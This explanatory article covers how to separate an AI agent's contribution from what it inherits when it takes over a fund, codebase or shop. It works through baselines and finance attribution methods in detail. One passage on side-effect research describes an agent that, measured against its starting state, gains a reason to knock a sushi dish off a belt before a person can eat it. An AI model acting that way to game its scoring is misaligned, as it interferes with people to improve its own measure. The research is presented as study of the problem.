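# Attributing outcomes to an AI agent that takes over an ongoing portfolio or project

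## What does it mean to separate an agent's contribution from what it inherited?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools to do things like place trades, edit files, order stock or write to customers. When an owner gives an agent work that is already under way, the agent is a successor. Its predecessor, who may be a person or another agent, leaves it an inherited position, which is the existing holdings, code, stock, debts, contracts and notes, along with any faults nobody has noticed yet. The handover is the moment when responsibility passes from predecessor to successor. Someone who later wants to know how much of the result was the agent's doing can't tell from the result alone, because it combines the effects of the agent's decisions, the predecessor's work, the state of the market and luck.

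Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who hand their stock portfolios to AI agents. An agent that takes over an existing account inherits shares bought earlier and may never have access to the reasons for buying them. If those shares go up, they raise the account's value whether or not the agent did anything useful.

The same difficulty arises in a codebase, where an agent may inherit faults rather than gains. If a company asks a coding agent to add a feature to software that others have been changing for years, and some automated tests fail afterwards, the fault may be new, but often it was there before the agent started. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), agents made successive changes to the same software. In two-thirds of the cases where an agent built on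 earlier agents' changes, some tests were already failing when it started.

The third case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. The first version lost money. After newer Claude models took over, weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten the shopkeeper's instructions, given it a customer database and a web browser, put a second AI agent above it as "CEO", and opened machines in New York and London. The customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had also begun to tire of pressing the shopkeeper for discounts. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic thought the shop may have started making money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it".

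### Contribution as a difference

An agent's contribution is the actual result minus the result under a stated baseline, where the baseline is an alternative course of events with which one compares what happened:

contribution = actual result − result under the baseline

Holland (1986) set out the idea in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, using a model developed by the statistician Donald Rubin. For a unit *u*, such as a patient, a field or a fund, Y_t(u) is the outcome if *u* gets treatment *t*, and Y_c(u) is the outcome if it gets the alternative *c*. The effect of *t* on *u* is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). In a takeover, *u* is the fund or shop as it stands at the handover, *t* is the agent taking charge, and *c* is whatever else might have happened. Holland wrote that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause", so the claim "the agent made us $5m" is incomplete unless the speaker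 says what the comparison is.

Only one of the two outcomes happens. The owner sees the year in which the agent ran the fund, but never the same year without it. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. The "scientific" solution infers the missing outcome from other observations, assuming the world is regular enough to allow this. The "statistical" solution exposes some units to *t* and others to *c*, and estimates an average effect rather than the effect in a single case. Both rely on assumptions that are usually untestable.

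How serious this problem is depends on the kind of work. The first method is easy for listed shares, because prices are public and anyone can calculate what a given set of holdings would have been worth, provided the agent's own trades were too small to move the market. The second works well for code, because an evaluator can copy the repository (the complete set of files) and run the same agent, or a different one, on as many copies as the budget allows. The shop is the hard case, because an evaluator can't copy an office lunchroom and its customers.

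### One fund, four baselines

A made-up fund shows how much the choice matters. At the handover it is worth $100m, with $50m in share A, $30m in B and $20m in C. The agent immediately moves $10m from A to B and then makes no more changes for a year. A returns 30% while B and C return nothing, so the fund ends the year at $52m + $40m + $20m = $112m.

| Baseline | Value at year's end | Agent's contribution |
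|---|---|---|
| Opening value | $100m | +$12m |
| Benchmark index, which returned 8% | $108m | +$4m |
| Predecessor's policy continued (stipulated) | $109m | +$3m |
| Inherited holdings left untouched | $115m | −$3m |

Readers can agree on every fact in this table and still truthfully say either that the agent made its owners $12m or that it cost them $3m.

Owners see the comparison with the opening value first. It measures how much richer they are, but it is the worst guide to what the agent did. The whole $12m gain came from the $40m of A that the predecessor had bought and the agent did not sell. The opening value shows what the fund would have been worth without the agent only if the fund would otherwise have sold everything on the first day and held the cash without earning interest.

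Researchers who study how to stop AI agents from causing unwanted side effects have met the same problem. They usually penalise an agent for how far the world has moved from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that using the agent's starting state as the baseline can give it a reason to interfere. In one toy environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it. The agent has nothing to do with this, but it loses points once the sushi is gone for good, so it has a reason to knock the dish off the belt. Measuring from the starting state attributes other people's actions to the agent, which counts against it here but in its favour in the fund example.

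The benchmark is a reasonable way to judge what owners got for their fees. A benchmark index is a standard basket of shares, and owners can usually buy something close to it for a very small fee, so a manager who charges more ought to beat it. Finance calls the difference between the two returns the active return, which here is 12% − 8% = 4%. This is a misleading measure of what the agent did, because the inherited holdings would have beaten the index by $7m if nobody had managed them, and the agent reduced that lead by $3m. An owner who pays the agent a bonus on the remaining $4m is paying it for the predecessor's choice of A.

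The frozen baseline is the result the inherited holdings would have produced if they had been left unchanged after the handover. The agent moved $10m from a share that rose 30% into one whose price did not change, so it finished $3m below this baseline. Because this comparison isolates the effect of the agent's changes, it is the natural one for a developer deciding which behaviour to train or an owner deciding how freely the agent may trade. *Measuring a Manager's Trajectory* (Tan, 2016) summarises a proposal to report this difference alongside the return over the benchmark, because a manager can be ahead on one and behind on the other.

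However, an agent measured against the frozen baseline gets no credit for leaving a good position alone, even though that can be its best decision of the year. An agent that changes nothing always scores zero. Our agent left $40m in A, when a more nervous manager might have sold all of it and forgone another $12m.

To judge whether they were right to replace the predecessor, the owners also need to know what the predecessor would have gone on to do. In the example, we assume the predecessor would have finished with $109m, so the change of manager was worth $3m. The predecessor's trading would have lost $6m against the untouched holdings, so the owners did well to switch but would have done better still if nobody had traded. The $109m is the least certain number in the table, because the others follow from published prices, while this one depends on how the predecessor would have reacted to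 a year it never managed. The evaluator may be able to keep running the predecessor with simulated trades if it was a program, but can only guess if it was a person who has since retired.

### Another successor, or no inheritance at all

Two further comparisons do not appear in the table. One is the replacement baseline, which is the result if a stated reference agent or manager had taken over instead, on the same day and with the same holdings. This is the baseline to use for capability, meaning whether this agent is better at the job than others who might do it. It also fixes the blind spot just described, since an agent that keeps A will come out ahead of a reference that sells it. The reference could be last year's model, a competent human, or a fixed rule such as restoring the original proportions every quarter. It has to be stated because the agent's contribution depends on it, and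 may be large relative to the fixed rule but small relative to the human.

To compare against a restart from scratch, the evaluator keeps the same agent but removes the inheritance, so the fund becomes $100m in cash and the half-finished software becomes the original repository. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. Each agent gets the same request and faces the same hidden tests twice, once starting from the original code and once from code in which an earlier agent had tried the task, failed, and declared it finished. All five agents did worse with the inherited work. The difference between the two results measures how much the inheritance helped or hurt the agent.

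Inherited work can leave an agent worse off than starting from nothing, even if the agent is free to discard it. In a fund of easily traded shares, this loss is small because the agent can sell everything on the first morning and pay no more than trading fees and tax. A coding agent could also discard an earlier attempt and start again, but it first has to recognise that the attempt is bad, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested mostly kept what they inherited.

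None of these subtractions explains the whole result. Holland distinguished between measuring the effects of causes and finding the causes of an effect, and chose to work on the former. The −$3m is a complete answer to a question of that kind, namely what difference the agent's takeover made compared with leaving the holdings alone. Explaining why the fund ended at $112m means finding the causes of an effect. Those causes include the predecessor, the agent, the company behind share A and a good deal of chance, and no single subtraction can divide the money among them.

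### When nobody can do nothing

The frozen baseline works for shares because holding them without trading is a normal thing to do. Even so, Tan warns that corporate actions (such as a merger that turns one company's shares into another's) and transfers between portfolios can look like the manager's decisions, and that the method ignores cash that clients pay in or take out. Tan also warns that it may not work for bonds or private equity. When a bond matures, for example, somebody has to decide where the money goes.

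For a shop, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had done anything gives a correct measure of the agent's contribution, but the owner learns almost nothing from it. Suppose the agent takes over on the 28th of the month, when rent is due on the 1st, the fridge will be empty within the week, and forty customers are waiting for replies. If nobody does anything, the shop closes. Any successor able to pay a bill and reorder cola would therefore be credited with roughly the value of the entire shop.

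This problem also arises in research on side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, lists three baselines: the state in which the agent started, the world if the agent had never acted, and the world if it stops acting from now on.

The last two baselines in *Low impact agency* assume that inaction is a harmless default. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that it often is not. An agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it stops acting. Assuming inaction from the start does not help if the agent took over from a human driver, because the car was already moving at the handover. The same problem arises when an agent takes over a running business.

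For the shop, the evaluator needs a caretaker, meaning a stated routine that pays bills when they are due, reorders whatever sold last month, keeps prices the same and answers customers with the standard replies. Lindner and colleagues consider the equivalent for machines, a default policy that experts know to be safe, and warn that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. The evaluator chooses every detail of the caretaker and may be tempted to adjust it, since a slightly more capable caretaker makes the successor look slightly worse. The evaluator should therefore write the routine down before seeing the result.

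Code falls between the two. Files do not change if nobody edits them, and the same tests run in the same environment should normally give the same results next month. But a live website built from those files can break without any edits, because its security certificates expire and the outside services it relies on change.

### Contribution, skill and good decisions

A contribution of −$3m does not show that the agent traded badly. Suppose that on the day of the handover all the available evidence gave A an even chance of rising or falling by 30%, and that B and C were sure to stay flat. Moving $10m out of A then cost nothing on average and made the fund less risky, which most owners would call sensible. A happened to rise, and the contribution against the frozen baseline was −$3m. If A had fallen, the fund would have ended at $88m and the untouched holdings at $85m, for a contribution of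 +$3m. The agent made the same decision with the same information in both cases, so the decision should be judged by what the agent knew, or could have found out, at the time.

An agent's skill is roughly the contribution it would make on average over many handovers, measured against the same kind of baseline. This use of an average is Holland's statistical solution. One fund over one year provides only one observation towards that average, and a bad manager with good luck can easily get the same result as a good manager.

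Even a precisely measured contribution is a limited guide to skill, because its size also depends on how much there was to improve. An excellent agent that inherits a fund it may not trade for a year will contribute nothing during that year. A mediocre agent may contribute a lot by fixing an obvious mistake its predecessor left, such as paying a supplier twice. Subtracting the baseline removes the inherited position from the result, but that position still limits how much the agent could add. Comparing two successors fairly therefore requires giving them the same inheritance, or at least a similar range of inheritances.

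### The clean start

Most tests of AI agents avoid all this by giving the agent nothing to inherit. Li and colleagues call this a clean start, meaning a starting state with no earlier work on the task, and report that software benchmarks "almost always" use one. Business simulations can use one too. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company with $1m in cash and no customers, and scores it on the company's cash after 500 simulated days. Any customers the company has at the end were gained while the agent was in charge. The simulated market and chance still affect the score, so *CEO-BENCH* also compares the agents with a simple rule-based program as a replacement baseline.

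The convention is useful because it gives every agent the same starting point, makes the test easy to repeat, and avoids arguments about what an inherited customer list was worth. But the score can mislead an owner who uses it to choose a successor. An agent that takes over has to work out which parts of somebody else's work to trust, and a clean start doesn't test this. When Li and colleagues gave agents inherited code, the rankings on one of their two source benchmarks reversed, so an owner who relied on the clean-start score could have chosen the wrong agent.

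## How does finance explain a manager's result, and why does that miss inheritance?

Investment firms have used a procedure called performance attribution to explain their managers' results to clients for more than half a century. An analyst divides the active return, which was 4 points for the fund in our running example, among the decisions that produced it, such as how much to put into each sector and which shares to buy there. The procedure doesn't identify who made each decision, which hardly matters when one manager built the whole portfolio but matters a great deal after a takeover.

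### Measuring the return

The analyst first has to calculate the return, which takes some care when money enters or leaves the fund. Suppose a manager starts with $100m and gains 20% in the first half of the year. The owner then adds $120m, and the fund loses 10% in the second half, ending the year at $216m. The owner has paid in $220m and lost $4m, but a dollar invested for the whole year grew to $1.08.

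That 8% is the time-weighted return. The analyst cuts the year at each deposit or withdrawal, finds the return for each piece and compounds them:

time-weighted return = (1 + 0.20) × (1 − 0.10) − 1 = 8%

The time-weighted return doesn't depend on the size of the fund, so the owner's badly timed deposit has no effect on it. The money-weighted return is the constant rate at which the owner's payments would have grown to the final value. Here it is the *x* that solves 100(1 + x)² + 120(1 + x) = 216, which is about −1.3% per half-year, or −2.5% over the year. It is negative because the fund held much more money when it fell than when it rose.

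Analysts normally use the time-weighted return when the manager does not control the cash flows, since a manager's record should not depend on when clients pay in. The Bank Administration Institute, an American banking body, recommended it in 1968 for comparing pension fund managers. Money-weighted returns are standard in private equity because the manager decides when to call for investors' money, so timing is part of the job. An AI agent allowed to borrow, or to ask its owner for more cash, would be in a similar position. In *Performance Attribution*, a history of the field, Bacon (2019) mentions a proposal to end the argument over which return to use by publishing both and explaining the difference.

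No money entered or left the running fund, so both measures give 12%. Both start on the day of the handover and value every holding at that day's market price, as though the agent had bought the entire portfolio that morning. Time-weighting removes the effect of the owner's deposits, but neither measure removes the effect of the predecessor's purchases.

### Portfolios that nobody held

To measure a decision's value, analysts compare the fund with imaginary portfolios that lack that decision. Bacon traces the idea to a 1972 report by Britain's Society of Investment Analysts, which proposed two "notional funds" for judging pension managers. In the running example, suppose A, B and C belong to three different sectors, and the benchmark index holds many shares in each sector. A sector's weight is the fraction of a portfolio's money invested in it, and the fund's weights here are those after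 the agent's trade.

| Sector | Benchmark weight | Benchmark return | Fund weight | Fund return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Whole portfolio | 100% | 8% | 100% | 12% |

The Society's "fully restrained" fund has benchmark weights and benchmark returns, so it is the index, which returned 8%. The "partly restrained" fund has the manager's weights but benchmark returns, as if the manager had decided how much to put into each sector and then bought each sector's index. It would have returned 40% × 20% + 40% × 0% + 20% × 5% = 9%, so the manager's sector weights added 1 point. The actual fund returned 12%, so the choice of shares within sectors added another 3 points.

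In 1977 the British actuary J.P. Holbrook put such portfolios into a sequence in which each step adds one kind of decision. The trustees of a pension fund first set a policy, meaning the long-run proportions of shares and bonds. The trustees or their managers then decide on temporary departures from the policy, which Holbrook called strategy. The last step is the selection of particular investments. Holbrook divided each portfolio's result by the previous one's. For the last two steps of our fund, this gives (1.09/1.08) × (1.12/1.09) = 1.12/1.08. Trustees could use the results to decide whether to change their policy, their procedures or their manager.

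Brinson, Hood and Beebower's *Determinants of Portfolio Performance* (1986) added a portfolio with benchmark weights and the manager's own return in each sector. In the example, this portfolio returns 35% × 30% = 10.5%, so share selection at the benchmark's weights is worth 2.5 points. Sector weighting is still worth 1 point. The remaining half point of the 4-point active return is the interaction, which arises because the fund had extra money in sector A, where its chosen share also beat the sector.

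Brinson and Fachler had published formulas for the individual sectors a year earlier, in 1985. Bacon found the same formulas in a discussion at the Faculty of Actuaries in 1974, so the method is older than its name. For sector *i*, let w_i and r_i be the fund's weight and return, and let W_i and b_i be the benchmark's. The return of the whole benchmark is b. Then:

allocation_i = (w_i − W_i) × (b_i − b)

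selection_i = W_i × (r_i − b_i)

interaction_i = (w_i − W_i) × (r_i − b_i)

Summed over all sectors, these equal the fund's return minus the benchmark's. The (b_i − b) in the allocation formula means extra weight in a sector earns credit only if the sector beat the whole index. A simpler version, which people associate with the 1986 paper, uses b_i alone and so rewards extra weight in any sector that rose. Both versions give the same total but different sector figures. The simpler version gives our fund +1.0 for holding more A than the index and nothing for holding less B. The Brinson-Fachler formula gives 5% × (20 − 8) = +0.6 for A and −5% × (0 − 8) = +0.4 for B. This is fairer, because avoiding a sector that lags the index is also a good decision.

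### What the agent gets credit for

All figures are in percentage points. Selection adds 35% × 10 = 3.5 in A and subtracts 20% × 5 = 1.0 in C, for a total of +2.5. Interaction adds 5% × 10 = 0.5, all in A. An analyst can apply the same formulas to the portfolio the predecessor left, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, as if nobody had traded since.

| Effect | Fund as the agent ran it | Inherited holdings untouched | Difference |
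|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | +1.0 | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Selection | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Interaction | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +4.0 | +7.0 | −3.0 |

The agent chose no shares, but the first column of figures, normally the only one owners see, makes it look good at choosing sectors and even better at choosing shares. The predecessor picked A over the other shares in its sector, so the selection effect would have been the same without the agent. The allocation effect is what remained of the predecessor's large bet on sector A after the agent cut it by two-thirds. The agent is credited with 4 points, although its only trade lowered the result by 3 points. If it had never traded, it would have been credited with 7.

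The arithmetic is correct, but w_i is the same whether the agent chose it, kept it after careful thought or never looked at it. Finance does separate people's decisions by level of authority. CFA Institute's *Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2025), part of the training course of the main professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes "macro" attribution, which covers the decisions of the fund's sponsor, from "micro" attribution, which covers those of the individual manager. Holbrook's sequence does something similar. But a predecessor and a successor hold the same post at different times, so both methods group their decisions together.

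A fund manager would probably reply that keeping a share is also a decision. Anyone who can sell A in seconds and doesn't must want to own it, so the successor should answer for the whole portfolio from the first day. This argument has some merit, because the frozen baseline gives an agent no credit for leaving a good position alone. It is stronger after three years than after three days, and stronger for listed shares than for assets that are slow or costly to sell. But it also credits the crashed program with choosing to keep its shares. Owners who want to reward good judgement in keeping A need evidence beyond the return that the agent exercised it.

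### Who gets the interaction?

Practitioners have argued about other weaknesses of the method for decades, most heatedly about the interaction term. *Equity Performance Attribution Methodology* (2011), from the fund research company Morningstar, gives an example of how odd it can look. A sector returns 8% while the whole index returns 2%. The manager holds proportionally less of the sector than the index does, and picks shares in it that return only 5%. Both decisions were bad, yet the interaction is positive because holding less of the sector reduced the harm from the poor picks.

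The common approach is to merge interaction into another effect. Morningstar merges it into the effect of whichever decision the manager makes second. A "top-down" manager sets sector weights and then picks shares, so interaction goes to selection. A "bottom-up" manager starts with individual shares, so it goes to allocation. CFA Institute's *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025), a draft for public comment, told firms to add interaction to selection or show it separately, and never to ignore it or split it evenly. The draft also called interaction an "unintended cross-product".

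Spaulding (2025), a performance consultant, commented that this wording was biased. Spaulding argued that interaction results from two real decisions, so an objective guide should not disparage it. Others whom Bacon cites think clients are right to find interaction meaningless. The final version of CFA Institute's *Guide for Return Attribution Reporting* (2026) prescribes no single method and says that attribution should reflect how the firm makes its decisions.

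After a handover, an analyst applying that principle has to ask whose decision process to follow. Under the usual top-down convention, our fund shows +1.0 for allocation and +3.0 for selection, against +3.0 and +4.0 for the untouched holdings. The agent's trade then seems to have lost 2 points in allocation and 1 in selection, although it involved no choice between shares in the same sector. If the analyst counts interaction as allocation instead, the figures are +1.5 and +2.5 against +4.5 and +2.5, and the whole 3-point loss correctly appears under allocation. The predecessor's shares were already in the portfolio when the agent changed the weights, so weighting was the second decision, even if both managers would describe themselves as top-down.

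### Choosing the benchmark and the sectors

The effects also depend on the index. If the owner had used one with the same sector returns but weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, it would have gained 11%, and the fund's lead would have been 1 point instead of 4. Allocation would have been −2.0, selection +4.0 and interaction −1.0. The agent would look like a bad judge of sectors instead of a good one, even though nothing about the fund had changed.

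CFA Institute lists conditions that a valid benchmark must meet. It should be unambiguous, investable, measurable, appropriate to the strategy and reflective of current investment opinions. It must also be specified in advance, and the manager must accept being accountable to it. If the benchmark is wrong, the attribution is invalid. These conditions are sensible and stop a firm from choosing a flattering index after the year is over. But a successor usually inherits, along with the shares, a benchmark that the predecessor accepted.

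When no benchmark fits, CFA Institute's draft advises firms to drop the comparison and show each holding's weight multiplied by its return. For our fund, this correctly attributes all 12 points to A but doesn't show who bought A.

Even a valid index leaves out what was already in the account. The alternative index above comes closer to reflecting it only because its weights happen to match the inherited ones. Its allocation and interaction effects add up to −3.0, which is exactly how much the agent's trade reduced the return, while the +4.0 selection effect is how much the predecessor's shares outperformed their sectors. The Brinson formulas would work just as well with the untouched holdings as the benchmark.

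Sector boundaries cause a similar difficulty. If the analyst treats A and B as one sector, the fund and the original index both have 80% in it, so the allocation effect is zero. The fund's return in the merged sector is 15% and the index's is 8.75%, which makes selection 80% × 6.25 − 1.0 = +4.0. The agent's sale of A to buy B then counts as a poor choice of share, whereas with separate sectors it counted as a poor choice of sector.

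Practitioners say attribution should follow the manager's decision process, so the results of a manager who chooses by country should be broken down by country, and those of one who chooses by industry, by industry. This works when one manager uses one approach throughout. If the predecessor chose by country and the successor chooses by industry, any single grouping will misdescribe one manager's decisions. CFA Institute's draft allows a firm to change its method if its strategy changes. That helps with the successor's later decisions but not with the inherited shares, because the predecessor chose them by country.

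### Effects that do not add up over time

Reports usually cover several periods, and the effects from each period do not add up to the effect over the whole. Suppose A made its entire 30% gain in the first half of the year, when its sector gained 20%, and sector C's 5% rise came in the second half. The fund returned 12% in the first half and 0% in the second, while the index returned 7% and 0.93%. The two active returns are +5.00 and −0.93 points, which add up to +4.07, but the fund beat the index by 4.00 points over the year. The totals differ because the base changed. By the second half, $100m invested in the index had grown to $107m, so a $1m gain was only 0.93%.

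In 1999 David Cariño published the solution used by the Frank Russell Company. Logarithms turn compounding into addition, so the logarithmic difference between fund and benchmark does add up over time. Cariño converts each period's effects into logarithmic terms and then converts the total back. With R_t for the fund's return in period *t* and B_t for the benchmark's, the conversion factor is:

k_t = [ln(1 + R_t) − ln(1 + B_t)] / (R_t − B_t)

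The factor for the whole year, k, uses the same formula with the full-year returns. The analyst multiplies every effect in period *t* by k_t / k and adds up the results. In the example, k₁ is 0.9134, k₂ is 0.9954 and k is 0.9092, so first-half effects grow by 0.5% and second-half effects by 9.5%.

| Effect | First half | Second half | Plain sum | Linked by Cariño's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | +1.00 | −0.04 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
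| Selection | +3.50 | −0.93 | +2.57 | +2.49 |
| Interaction | +0.50 | +0.04 | +0.54 | +0.55 |
| Total | +5.00 | −0.93 | +4.07 | +4.00 |

The linked effects now add up, but they still differ slightly from the +1.0, +2.5 and +0.5 we got from treating the year as one period. This is because the fund's weights had drifted by July, and the second-half calculation starts from the new weights.

Other methods spread the discrepancy differently. Menchero's changes each effect as little as possible. Frongello's compounds effects forward, so swapping the two half-years would change the answer. Frongello considers this a strength, while critics consider it a weakness. Jiang and Sáenz, in *The Associative Property of Attribution Linking*, reject Menchero's method because it isn't associative. Roughly, a method is associative if linking months into quarters and then quarters into a year gives the same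 answer as linking the months directly. Cariño's method is associative because the quarterly factors cancel.

The other solution is to divide returns instead of subtracting them, as Holbrook did. The fund's geometric excess return is 1.12/1.08 − 1 = 3.70%, and the half-yearly geometric excess returns compound to exactly that figure. Bacon, who developed one of the geometric models, prefers this approach. Spaulding objects that it needs its own adjustment factor to make the effects add up within a single period.

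Linking methods matter to firms whose clients notice when a table doesn't add up, but they have little to do with inheritance. In this example, the choice of method affects 0.07 of a point, while the untouched holdings account for 7 points.

Bacon reports one dispute about time periods that bears on takeovers. Many firms calculate attribution every day, partly to get early warning when a portfolio drifts from its intended risks. DiBartolomeo (2003) objected to using the daily figures as evidence of skill, because a manager does not build a new portfolio each morning. Treating the days as independent makes analysts too confident that they have found a skilled manager. An agent that holds inherited shares is an extreme case, because after a year it has about 250 daily selection scores for A that all reflect one purchase somebody else made.

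### The trade in the residual

Some attribution reports do show the agent's own effect, but in the residual, the part of the active return that the calculated effects do not explain. Analysts try to eliminate this residual. Transaction-based attribution uses a fund's holdings and all its trades, so its effects should add up to the actual return. Holdings-based attribution uses only what the fund held at the start of each period. It is cheaper, but it leaves a residual because it ignores trades within the period.

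If an analyst uses the holdings at the handover and treats the year as one period, the effects add up to +7.0, because they are calculated as if the agent had left the holdings untouched. The fund beat the index by only 4.0, so the residual is −3.0, which is what the agent's trade cost.

Practitioners see a residual like this as a sign that the data are too coarse. Morningstar recommends updating the holdings frequently, especially for funds that trade a lot. If our analyst updated them on the second day, the residual would almost vanish. The report would describe the fund more accurately, but readers would learn less about the agent, because positive figures of +1.0 for allocation and +0.5 for interaction would hide the cost of the trade.

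Some firms present the residual as a "trading effect". CFA Institute's draft warns that the label can mislead, because residuals also come from mismatched prices, missing instruments, corporate actions and errors in the index.

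## How can the effect of the successor's own changes be isolated?

Standard attribution compared the fund with an index, so it didn't show the cost of the agent's only trade. An analyst can reveal that cost by comparing the fund with its own earlier holdings. Academics, banks and pension consultants each have a version of this comparison, differing mainly in how old the earlier holdings are.

### Trajectory

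The simplest version is the one that Tan summarised. Daniel Blum of the bank JP Morgan proposed it and called it trajectory:

trajectory = R − Σ w_i × r_i

R is the portfolio's actual return over the period, w_i is the fraction invested in holding *i* at the start, and r_i is that holding's return. The sum is the return from buying and holding the opening portfolio, which is the frozen baseline if the period starts at the handover. For the example fund, the sum is 50% × 30% + 30% × 0% + 20% × 0% = 15%, so the trajectory is 12% − 15% = −3 percentage points, or −$3m.

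Blum proposed plotting trajectory against excess return over the benchmark, which sorts managers into four groups, and letting owners use the plot to decide whom to keep. Our agent is ahead of the benchmark (+4) but has a negative trajectory (−3). For a manager ten years into the job, that combination means the older choices are paying off and the recent ones aren't. A successor in its first year didn't make the older choices, so only the −3 measures the effect of its own decisions.

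### The portfolio change measure

Academics had been using old holdings as a yardstick for much longer. Grinblatt and Titman (1993), in *Performance Measurement without Benchmarks*, started from the thought that a manager who knows something will move money into shares before they do well. Their portfolio change measure is:

(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_i (w_i,t − w_i,t−τ) × r_i,t+1

For each period *t* (of *T* in total), the analyst multiplies the change in each share's weight over the previous τ periods by the share's return in the next period, then adds up the results. The sum has to cover every share because an informed manager may buy one share and sell a related one to limit the risk, and the sale can look like a mistake on its own.

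Grinblatt and Titman found that mutual fund managers' choices earned significantly positive risk-adjusted returns from 1976 to 1985, particularly in aggressive growth funds. Investors did not necessarily receive those returns. Ferson and Wang (2020) point out in *A Panel Regression Approach to Holdings-based Fund Performance Measures* that such figures are hypothetical and leave out trading costs and fees.

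If we treat the year as one period and the inherited weights as the old weights, the measure for our agent is (40% − 50%) × 30% = −3 points, the same as its trajectory. The two agree because the agent traded only once, at the start. In general, the measure understates the value of the manager's information if the lag τ is too short, because the old weights already reflect that information. If τ is too long, the portfolio's risk may have changed in between, and the measure doesn't adjust for risk. Ferson and Wang follow Grinblatt and Titman in using a lag of one year.

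After a handover, the evaluator should compare the successor's portfolio with the weights held at the handover, rather than with the portfolio from one year earlier. With a rolling one-year lag, an analyst three months in is comparing the successor's portfolio with the one the predecessor held nine months before leaving, so the successor gets credit or blame for the predecessor's last nine months of trading. After the first year, both portfolios are the successor's own, and the comparison no longer includes the inherited one.

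The old weights also need to move with prices. Ferson and Khang (2002), in *Conditional Performance Measurement Using Portfolio Weights*, note that the plain lagged weight describes a portfolio continually rebalanced to its old proportions. Suppose nobody trades in our inherited fund and A gains 30% in the first half of the year. A's weight rises from 50% to 56.5%. If A then gains another 10%, the plain measure shows 6.5% × 10% = 0.65 points of apparent skill. Ferson and Khang remove this by replacing the lagged weight with what it would have become under buy-and-hold.

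Their other correction concerns what counts as skill. Grinblatt and Titman had listed four ways an uninformed manager could score well:

- buying shares whose risk and expected return have both risen for a while, such as takeover targets
- exploiting patterns in which past returns help predict later ones
- exploiting the tendency of some shares to do well in January
- gradually changing the portfolio's risk

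All four rely on public information. Ferson and Khang therefore take each share's return, subtract the part that public information would have predicted, and multiply the remainder by the change in the share's weight. They tested this measure on managers who invested in shares for American pension funds from 1985 to 1994. The managers appeared to beat the market on ordinary measures based on returns, but their performance was neutral on the new measure.

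An agent that simply buys whatever rose last quarter can thus earn the owner more than the frozen baseline would have if the trend continues. But a few lines of code could have earned the same money, which is a reason to use such a rule as the replacement baseline.

### The return gap

Outsiders can't calculate any of this precisely, because a mutual fund publishes its holdings only on certain dates. Kacperczyk, Sialm and Zheng (2008), in *Unobserved Actions of Mutual Funds*, made use of that limitation. They compared what a fund earned with what its last published holdings would have earned:

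return gap = reported return − (return on last disclosed holdings − expenses)

The gap combines the effects of everything the fund did out of sight, including good trades, bad trades and trading costs. Kacperczyk and colleagues found that some funds' hidden actions persistently added value while other funds' persistently destroyed it. The gap also predicted later performance, which it would not do if it were mostly noise. Investors seem to have noticed the gap, as Dyakov and Verbeek (2019), in *Can Mutual Fund Investors Distinguish Good from Bad Managers?*, report that money flows towards funds with higher gaps, more strongly where the investors are more sophisticated, and that this improves investors' results on average.

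The return gap uses as evidence the residual that attribution analysts try to eliminate. If the predecessor's closing portfolio was the last one published before our agent's year, and there were no fees, the agent's return gap is −3 points. An owner normally has the log of every order the agent placed, so they don't need to infer the trades from a gap. The persistence result is still encouraging, because it suggests that differences from old holdings can reflect the manager as well as luck.

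### Yesterday's positions at today's prices

Banks make the same comparison every evening. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, defines two daily figures for a trading desk. Hypothetical profit and loss is what the desk would have made or lost by keeping the positions it held at yesterday's close, valued at today's closing prices. Actual profit and loss also includes trades made during the day and new or modified deals. Both figures exclude commissions and fees.

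Suppose a trading desk ended yesterday with 10,000 shares of one company priced at $50, and they closed today at $52. During the day the desk sold 4,000 of them at $51. It also bought 5,000 shares of another company at $20, and those closed at $19.50.

| Source of profit | Amount |
|---|---|
| 10,000 shares held overnight, revalued from $50 to $52 | +$20,000 |
| Selling 4,000 of them at $51 and missing the last dollar | −$4,000 |
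| Buying 5,000 new shares at $20 that closed at $19.50 | −$2,500 |
| Actual profit | +$13,500 |

The hypothetical profit is $20,000, and today's dealing reduced it by $6,500. The committee wants these figures for testing banks' risk models, not for judging traders. Last night's estimate of how much the desk might lose today could not allow for deals made since, so the hypothetical figure is a fairer test of the model.

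If a successor took over the desk at yesterday's close, the table also separates the result of the inherited position from the result of the successor's trades, but only for the first day. Tomorrow's overnight position will be 6,000 of the old shares and 5,000 of the new ones, so tomorrow's hypothetical profit will mix the effects of both managers' choices. To keep them separate, the bank would have to keep revaluing the whole inherited position every evening, including the 4,000 shares it no longer owns.

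### The cost of rearranging an inheritance

The running example lets the agent move $10m from A to B for nothing. Real trades cost money, and a successor that wants a very different portfolio has to make a lot of them. Perold (1988), in *The Implementation Shortfall*, gave the standard measure its name:

implementation shortfall = return on the paper portfolio − return on the real portfolio

The paper portfolio holds what the manager decided to hold, bought without costs at the price at the time of the decision. The shortfall therefore includes commissions, taxes, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of the manager's own orders on the price, and any price change while the manager waited.

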